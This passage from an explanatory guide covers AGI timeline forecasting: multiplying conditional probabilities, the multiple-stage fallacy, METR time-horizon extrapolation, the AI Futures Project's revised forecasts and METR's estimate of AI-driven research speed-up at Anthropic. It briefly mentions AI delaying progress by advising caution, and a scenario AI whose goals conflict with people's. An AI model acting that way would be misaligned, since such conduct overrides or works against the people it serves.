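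Davidson uses several reference classes, weights them by relevance, and takes no more than one digit of the answer seriously. He also says to stop relying on them when there is better evidence. Once Apple has announced a release date for the next iPhone, that date is a better guide than a base rate, and a steady trend in the number of transistors on a chip is a better guide to its next milestone than the history of other inventions. People who expect AGI soon think AI now has trends like this. Many sceptics accept the trends but doubt that they measure the distance to AGI.

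## Multiplying the steps of an argument

People who accept that AI is improving quickly may still think that many other things have to go right before it transforms the economy. A forecaster can turn this view into a number by listing everything the milestone requires and multiplying the probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Longer lists follow the same pattern. The formula is exact, but only if the probability of each step is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded.

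### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. These are their steps, with a running product added:

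| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
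| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first three steps lower the final probability more than the other seven combined. By these estimates, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the three won't happen by 2043. Someone certain of all three would still get only 10% from multiplying the other seven.

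Some of the estimates look low three and a half years later. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are good evidence for the first step, although that step requires algorithms that can learn nearly any human task, not just mathematics. The surge in spending on data centres makes the fifth step more likely. None of the five derailments has happened so far, but if the risks are spread evenly over 20 years, that only raises the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 45%.

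The second step is harder to judge. Sanders expected AI to learn slowly wherever practice is expensive and hard to simulate, as in driving a car or teaching children to swim. He said his view would stay the same if driverless taxis were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere. He would take cars that could quickly learn the rules and signs of new countries by then as strong evidence for earlier AGI, and taxis that still struggled in crowded car parks as evidence against it.

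The third step has the lowest probability, 16%, which depends on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. One critic replied that self-driving cars need only about 10¹⁴, although driving uses a good part of the brain. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but said the cars were still much less adaptable than human drivers. He thought lowering the brain estimate 10-fold to 100-fold would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. With no other changes, the final answer would still be below 1%.

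### Ten likely steps, one unlikely result

The product is very sensitive to small differences that apply to every step:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

Three forecasters who gave every one of ten steps 60%, 80% and 90% respectively would probably all call each step "likely" in conversation, yet the highest of their final probabilities is almost 60 times the lowest. The steps must average 93% for the final probability to reach 50%. Ten steps at 58% each would give roughly the same product as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps.

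Sanders argued that the low total came from being uncertain about each step, and that people who expect AGI by 2043 are the ones making confident claims. But 0.4% is also a confident claim, since it means odds of about 250 to 1 against. Several readers thought the paper had committed what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, making an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages.

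Yudkowsky's main example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1/64, or about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four stages. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%, and he won the nomination.

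Silver's original forecast may still have been reasonable. Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump's success surprised many people, and places the error in the last two stages. Replacing Silver's combined 25% for those stages with the markets' 74% raises his total only from 1.6% to 4.6%.

### Steps that succeed together

Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by how things looked in August 2015, when he should have assumed that Trump had already won four earlier stages. Whatever had carried Trump that far would probably still be helping him.

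An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it's fast, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it's slow, each has a 30% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ = 17%

Each success is evidence that progress is fast, so the second step has a 75% chance once the first has succeeded, the third has an 84% chance once the first two have, and the later ones approach 90%.

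The rule is hard to follow even for people who know it. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers this the method's biggest problem. It compares the forecaster to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. The trader should hesitate before betting against it on Boeing, even without knowing why the market was right about the other three. Similarly, a sceptic who imagines AI passing three steps that looked doubtful should trust the optimists more on the fourth, but this is hard to do when the successes are only imagined.

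Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this problem. Their 46% for chips and power is much higher than the figure they would have given without assuming success at the earlier steps. But one critic pointed out that their estimate for war depended heavily on Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips today. If the world had massively expanded chip production, as the fifth step assumes, Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might be too closely tied to where factories are now.

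### Steps that AI might not need

The formula gives the probability that every step on the list happens. If AI can reach the milestone without one of them, the probability of reaching it is higher than that.

This can happen when success in one area makes up for failure in another. More efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and cleverer AI can work with worse robots. One of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's critics compared their method to a mistake about adding random numbers. For example, suppose a student has a 50% chance of beating the average in each of five subjects, and the scores are independent and equally variable. The chance of beating it in all five is 1/32, or 3%. But if the student only needs an above-average total, the chance is 50%, because a good mark in physics can make up for a bad one in history.

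Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. The critic replied that this didn't help, and was right about the exam case. If only the total score matters, the chance of beating the average in all five subjects is the wrong quantity to estimate, however carefully someone does it.

The list was also lopsided, with five events that could derail AI and none that could speed it up. Another critic added an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI, and an investment boom. If any one of these could put AI back on track, and each had a 5% chance of doing so, the paper's total would rise from 0.4% to 14.2%. Even at 1% each, it would rise to about 3%. Sanders thought it very reasonable to include such events.

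The critic conceded that, by the paper's estimates, AI would often miss the 2043 deadline by decades, so a boost might not be enough. But investment is now booming, and a list of only requirements and dangers leaves out how much that might help.

### Reluctance to write 97%

People tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. Yudkowsky argues that this lets a forecaster push the probability of almost anything towards zero by adding stages, and that people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this. The markets gave Trump a 74% chance of nomination, which implied something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. Yudkowsky says those numbers would have sounded overconfident without the markets.

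Suppose a forecaster gives a step an 80% chance and then divides it into three smaller ones. The smaller steps must average about 93% to keep the combined probability at 80%. If the forecaster cautiously gives each one 85%, the combined probability falls to 61%, although nothing about the world has changed.

Sanders defended keeping doubtful steps on the list by saying that removing one means treating it as 100% certain. That is true, but giving it 60% or 70% can be a larger error. If the right probability is 97%, leaving the step out makes the product about 3% too high, while giving it 70% makes the product 28% too low.

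### The case for listing the steps

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. His most extreme example came from the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future medicine will revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional, that he knew of no other route to success nearly as likely, and that he wanted more examples before calling the method a fallacy.

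There is little evidence on either side. One surprising nomination can't show that the method usually gives answers that are too low. *Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that it does, but acknowledges the lack of good data.

Leaving steps out causes the opposite error. The probability that two things will both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* illustrates this with two predictions from Joe Biden's presidency. The first was that Kamala Harris would become the next president, and the second was that Biden would be removed from office and Harris would become president. The second can't be more likely, because it describes only one of the ways the first could happen. But the extra detail can make it sound more believable, because it explains how Harris would become president.

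A story in which AI companies keep scaling until they reach AGI can be persuasive in the same way. It depends on no war stopping the supply of chips and no government intervening, but readers may not notice these conditions because the story leaves them out. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each of their five derailments only a 5–30% chance, which left a 38% chance of avoiding them all. Even someone who finds these numbers too gloomy should check whether their own forecast allows for such events.

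### Several routes to the same result

If any one of several routes would be enough, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failure instead. For five independent routes with a 15% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

Five unlikely routes therefore make the result more likely than not. An optimist could argue this way that AGI will arrive by some date, listing routes such as larger language models, AI that learns from video, and simulated brains.

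*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many routes to an outcome can inflate its probability, just as listing many requirements can shrink it. If the right figure for each route is 5% instead of 15%, the total is 23%. People who are reluctant to write very low numbers will often overestimate each route, and adding more routes makes the error worse.

Treating connected routes as independent also inflates the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose there's an even chance that computing power will be plentiful, and that each of five routes has a 30% chance of succeeding if it is and no chance if it isn't. Each route still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 56% to 42%. A shared cause makes it more likely that every step in a chain succeeds, but less likely that at least one of several routes does. Ignoring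 shared causes therefore tends to make pessimists' estimates too low and optimists' estimates too high.

### How detailed a scenario should be

Every event added to a scenario is another step that must happen for the whole scenario to come true. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the team behind *AI 2027* wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. For example, they had to give their fictional AI particular goals, and he recalled putting the chance of those exact goals at perhaps 10% or 20%.

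He thinks the detail was worth it because readers can point to the event they disagree with and say what they expect instead. It also forced the team to test its ideas. For a while they tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on making AI safe during a pause of only two or three months, but they had trouble finding one that seemed realistic. If the scenario had been vaguer, they could have written that the world "slows down and solves the problem" without anyone noticing the difficulty.

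Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't produce the most realistic story. Lifland gives the example of something extraordinary that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97²⁴ = 52%

The uneventful version is therefore slightly more likely than not to be wrong, but it is still much more likely to be right than any version that puts the event in a particular month. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises, though each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

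Multiplying the chances of all the details is thus a poor way to judge a scenario, since any detailed description of the future would fail that test. It is better to estimate the probabilities of the few claims that matter. Lifland says that for *AI 2027* these were the timing, whether the AI's goals conflicted with people's, and how far the government got involved. The team tried to write what it thought most likely on those points.

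### When to split an argument

Splitting works best when every step is necessary and has its own evidence. Online businesses use it to predict how many visitors will buy something, because they can measure how many people click, fill in the form and pay. One commenter on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper said such estimates are much better than guessing the overall rate. AGI has no such data, so a forecaster needs to be more careful:

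- Include a step only if the milestone is nearly impossible without it. If progress in one area can replace progress in another, estimate them together.
- Combine steps that share a cause. One probability for "war, recession or regulation delays AI past the deadline" is easier to keep realistic than a separate number for each.
- Before estimating a step, describe the world in which all the earlier ones have succeeded, including what probably made them succeed.
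- For every list of things that could go wrong, make another of things that could go unexpectedly well.

Estimating the whole probability directly before multiplying also helps. B's weighted scenarios gave AI an 18.5% chance of being able to do every remote job by the end of 2030. To reach that figure by multiplying, five steps would have to average 71%, and ten would have to average 84%. If B's estimates for the steps are much lower, B should look for the step responsible before trusting either answer. B may have forgotten a real obstacle when making the direct estimate, or counted the same obstacle twice in the list.

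Another check is to suppose that the first few steps have succeeded and estimate the chance of the final outcome directly. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's first three steps had all succeeded, the world would know how to build AGI that learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour to run. Their other steps imply only a 10% chance that such AI would be doing nearly all human work by 2043. A forecaster who would give a much higher number in that world should raise the later probabilities. Silver could have run the same check in 2015 by estimating Trump's chances after four victories.

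## Turning measured trends into dates

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to AGI has to guess, because nobody has data on how often researchers invent the algorithms for it. Extrapolating a trend at least starts from measurements. The best-known measure for AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

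METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to AI systems. It records how long the people take and treats that time as the length of the task. It then fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the AI's success rate falls as t increases. The success rate is 50% when t equals h, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, and if b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

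A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people three hours, and the AI usually finishes them sooner. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, calculated from METR's data that AI systems were about five times as fast as people on average.

The measurement also depends on which tasks METR uses. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53 others, and revised the estimate of how long people take for 26 of those. Changes like these can move an AI's measured horizon even though the AI hasn't changed.

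### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a milestone is

time to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

METR's figure for May 2026 was 3.1 hours at 80% success. Suppose AI will be able to automate coding fully once it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 645 times as long as 3.1 hours, and the base-2 logarithm of 645 is 9.3, so 9.3 doublings are still needed. At four months per doubling, they would take 37 months, until June 2029.

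The doublings might also speed up. If each takes 10% less time than the last, starting from a first doubling time D, then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

and the 37 months become 25. This table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions:

| Required horizon | First doubling takes | Later doublings | Wait from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 4 months | 10% shorter each time | 25 months | June 2028 |
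| 1 work-year | 4 months | The same | 37 months | June 2029 |
| 1 work-year | 4 months | 10% longer each time | 57 months | February 2031 |
| 3 work-years | 5.5 months | The same | 60 months | May 2031 |
| 1 work-year | 7 months | The same | 65 months | October 2031 |

If the horizon doubles steadily, even a large error in the required horizon doesn't move the forecast date much. With a four-month doubling time, making the required horizon ten times longer adds only 13 months. An error in the doubling time is worse because it changes the whole wait in proportion.

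If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a reason to take such curves seriously. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can run a month-long project has already learned most of what a longer one requires. They weren't sure that this applies to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

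### Which part of the trend to extend

METR's data give different doubling times for different periods. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, the one-year requirement would take 64, 57 and 41 months to meet, respectively.

A longer record smooths out lucky and unlucky releases, but it also includes years when companies trained AI differently. METR noted early on that progress might have sped up in 2024, though that estimate rested on only six data points. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update to the measurements, reports that the faster trend held, with recent horizons doubling about every 3.5 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate of one doubling every seven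 months.

Most other measures also show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability, then compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. These results make a doubling time of four months easier to defend than one of seven, but they don't show how long the faster trend will last.

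### No measurement fixes the required horizon

METR can measure the length of tasks that today's AI can handle, but not the length AI must reach before it can replace a company's programmers. The only way to find out is to wait until AI replaces them and then measure what length of task it can handle.

Lifland and Jurkovic had the same data and gave very different answers. They were forecasting a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Here are their estimates, with the waits they imply from 3.1 hours at a steady four months per doubling:

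| Required 80% horizon | Whose estimate | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Low end of Jurkovic's 80% interval | 9 months |
| 1 month | Low end of Lifland's | 23 months |
| 1.5 months | Jurkovic's central estimate | 25 months |
| 2 work-years | High end of Jurkovic's | 41 months |
| 10 years | Lifland's central estimate | 51 months |
| 1,200 years | High end of Lifland's | 78 months |

Lifland's 1,200-year horizon is so long because it allows for the difference between tests and real work. On real work, timed with the best people and strong incentives, the central estimate was only six months. He thought this corresponded to ten years on METR's own tasks, using the human times METR records. An AI might manage very long test tasks and still struggle with a real project, where the instructions are vague and nobody has written an automatic check for success.

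### The April 2025 forecast

The forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic was the research behind the date in *AI 2027*, and it used two models. One was a more elaborate version of the horizon formula. It started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and shorter recent estimates. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take as long as the last, 45% that it would take 10% less time, and 10% that it would take 10% more.

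AI needs 16.3 doublings to get from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten-year requirement. If every doubling takes the same time, this takes 73 months and ends in spring 2031, three years later than if each doubling is faster than the last, which takes 37 months and ends in spring 2028. Lifland considered the two cases equally likely.

The other model started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared AI with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best people on five of its tasks, then added the time needed to close the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. Their central estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

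| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger and more complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months, though adding medians is only approximate because the distributions are skewed. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonably good data for task length and for cost and speed, and said they had estimated the other rows much less rigorously. Those other rows make up about 18 of Lifland's 43 months, but 48 of the 75 months that the professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected. Most of the disagreement between Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters was therefore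 about gaps that nobody had measured well.

In April, Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 from the horizon model. With the gaps model, Lifland got 2028, Jurkovic 2027 and FutureSearch 2032. They then allowed for what the models left out and arrived at overall medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033, respectively. In May, Lifland revised both models in response to feedback. His new medians were each two years later, 2029 for the horizon model and 2030 for the gaps model.

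### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. One objection was that the curve with shrinking doubling times determines much of the answer by itself. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the whole series ends within 45 months, whatever the starting point. If AI in March 2025 could manage only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the starting point would be 900 times lower, but this would delay reaching Lifland's ten-year requirement by only about five months.

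titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly, and that the authors had given only thin reasons for expecting it to fit the future. Another complaint was about RE-Bench. The forecast displayed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation drew the date when AI would match the best people from the authors' own estimates instead.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he still thought that accelerating growth was plausible and that a rough model was better than none. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They argued that this was unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

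They also disclosed a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on AI research before the milestone. In their example, AI speeds up progress 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end. Halfway through, the speed-up should have been 1.87-fold, but the code made it 3.06-fold. The bug made the model's median date about nine months too early.

titotal's objection to the curve is a strong one, and the correction of the bug doesn't answer it. But the objection counts against confidence in 2027 more than it supports any later date. A model with steady doublings also assumes a curve, and METR's later data show that progress sped up.

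### December 2025: a new model and a later date

The AI Futures Project replaced both models in December 2025. The new model tracks "effective compute", the computation used to train AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It uses METR's horizons as a guide to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires, then simulates how quickly companies will reach that amount. In the simulation, research speeds up as AI takes over more coding, so effective compute grows faster.

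The new model's date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's, the largest change in any of the project's forecasts. The team attributed this mainly to changes in how it modelled AI progress, which hadn't itself slowed down. In particular, the team now expected AI to speed up research much less before coding was fully automated.

The new milestone is the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder milestone used in April 2025, so comparing the two dates slightly understates the delay.

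### April 2026: what moved the date back

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2030. The team had added METR's enlarged task set and results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

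The basic formula gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. From 3.1 hours, his old inputs give a wait of 60 months and his new ones 37:

| | Doubling time 5.5 months | Doubling time 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 work-years required | 60 months | 44 months |
| 1 work-year required | 51 months | 37 months |

The faster doubling time explains about two-thirds of the 23-month difference, and the shorter required horizon explains the rest. METR's data supported the change in doubling time, although Kokotajlo and Lifland still chose slightly different numbers. The change in the required horizon was almost entirely a judgement. Seeing an impressive AI is some evidence that automation is close, but it can't establish that a one-year horizon is enough.

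The team also pointed to evidence outside the tests. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still stood by their predictions that AI would soon automate AI research. The team gave these predictions a little weight, noting that many other researchers disagreed.

### August 2026: coding speed and revenue

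By August the team had lost some confidence in horizons as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also thought disagreements about shrinking doubling times could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, and gave the most weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

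An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

time to go = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

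It is easier to guess what uplift would mean full automation than what horizon would, but present uplift is harder to measure. The published estimates are far apart. Using each of them with Kokotajlo's other two inputs gives these dates:

| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's experiment | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's experiment | May 2029 |
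| 2 | Kokotajlo's judgement | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

The sources for both ends of this range have known flaws. METR (2026) warned that its experiment had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if that meant doing some tasks without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured uplift too low. It was also hard to time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

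Staff surveys probably err in the other direction. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get.

The doubling time comes from even less data. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 and then, about seven months later, at 4. The amount above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

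He argued that if employees always exaggerate by the same amount, the growth rate could still be right. But a footnote from the AI Futures Project shows that the earlier survey's figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the later survey's was a geometric mean. Part of the apparent growth may come from that difference.

Another survey suggests slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. In the same formula, the gain above 1 doubled about every seven months over the past year and would double about every 20 months over the next. Growing from 2 to 20 would take a little over two years at the faster rate and more than seven at the slower one. The survey asked about the value of work, not the speed of coding, so the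 dates aren't directly comparable, but the respondents' forecast is hard to reconcile with a five-month doubling time.

The other new method uses revenue. The authors found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They then estimated how much the leading company would earn when an Automated Coder arrived. If that were 100 times today's revenue, for example, AI would need to gain another 30 points, which would take two years at 15 points a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, as well as on AI capability. The method also relies on a judgement about how much revenue to expect when an Automated Coder arrives.

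All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The authors found this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to choose inputs before seeing the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he chose his. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when one person picks the inputs for all of them.

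The authors then adjusted the results for what the model might have missed. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. Their final forecasts, which assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
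| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### November 2026: METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Less than three months later, new evidence changed all these forecasts. METR had spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

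METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports growth of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated the ratio of the new pace to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, a year of Anthropic's progress at the new pace equals almost two years at the old one.

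The result depends partly on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Which Anthropic models are included matters less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Nearly all the analyses show some acceleration, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

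The cause is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it. METR thought other factors had helped in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help its competitors.

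### From twice the pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

If AI caused only half the acceleration, the speed-up would be 1.45-fold. If AI caused 80% of it but METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is the better measure of the pace, the speed-up would be about 1.3-fold. The 1.7 figure therefore depends on both a measurement with a wide range and a guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Karthik Tadepalli doubts the guess because more computing power for experiments might explain much of the acceleration (Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*).

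Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a much larger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using the example of doubling the overall pace. AI improves through more training computation and better algorithms. If computation grows at its old rate and normally provides between a third and a half of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra used a slightly wider range of two to three times.

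Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter about equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour if there is no extra computing power for experiments. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thought the uplift needed by now might be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about twelvefold in informal polls. The two figures are close, but the polls are weak evidence, and her calculation gives a much smaller uplift if experiments also received more computing power than usual.

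### Six ways to date a Superhuman AI Researcher

Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, which was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Before METR's report, he had put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues responded by trying several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
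|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift to AI company staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
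| The August model, restricted to futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend a trend without including any further speed-up from automation, so the authors thought the dates might be too late. They also warned that self-reported uplift might be too high, which would make the dates based on it too early. The research taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The method based on uplift per point gives July if AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, and December if the self-reports are accurate. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating, which is one of the main things people dispute.

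The last method starts with many futures simulated by the August model, each with different values for its uncertain inputs. It keeps only those in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, then takes the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among them. The date is so early because AI tends to have better research taste in these futures than under the simple trend, and because they include further automation.

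Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the dates later, because in many of the fastest futures AI's contribution grew more steeply over those six months than from 1.2 to 1.7.

### How much of the November forecast comes from data

The measured change in pace can by itself move a forecast date considerably. Suppose a milestone was three years away at the pace before October 2025. At 1.9 times that pace, it is 19 months away, and at 1.4 times, 26 months. Across METR's full range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, the wait runs from 33 months to 12. This calculation does not use METR's guess about AI's 80% share.

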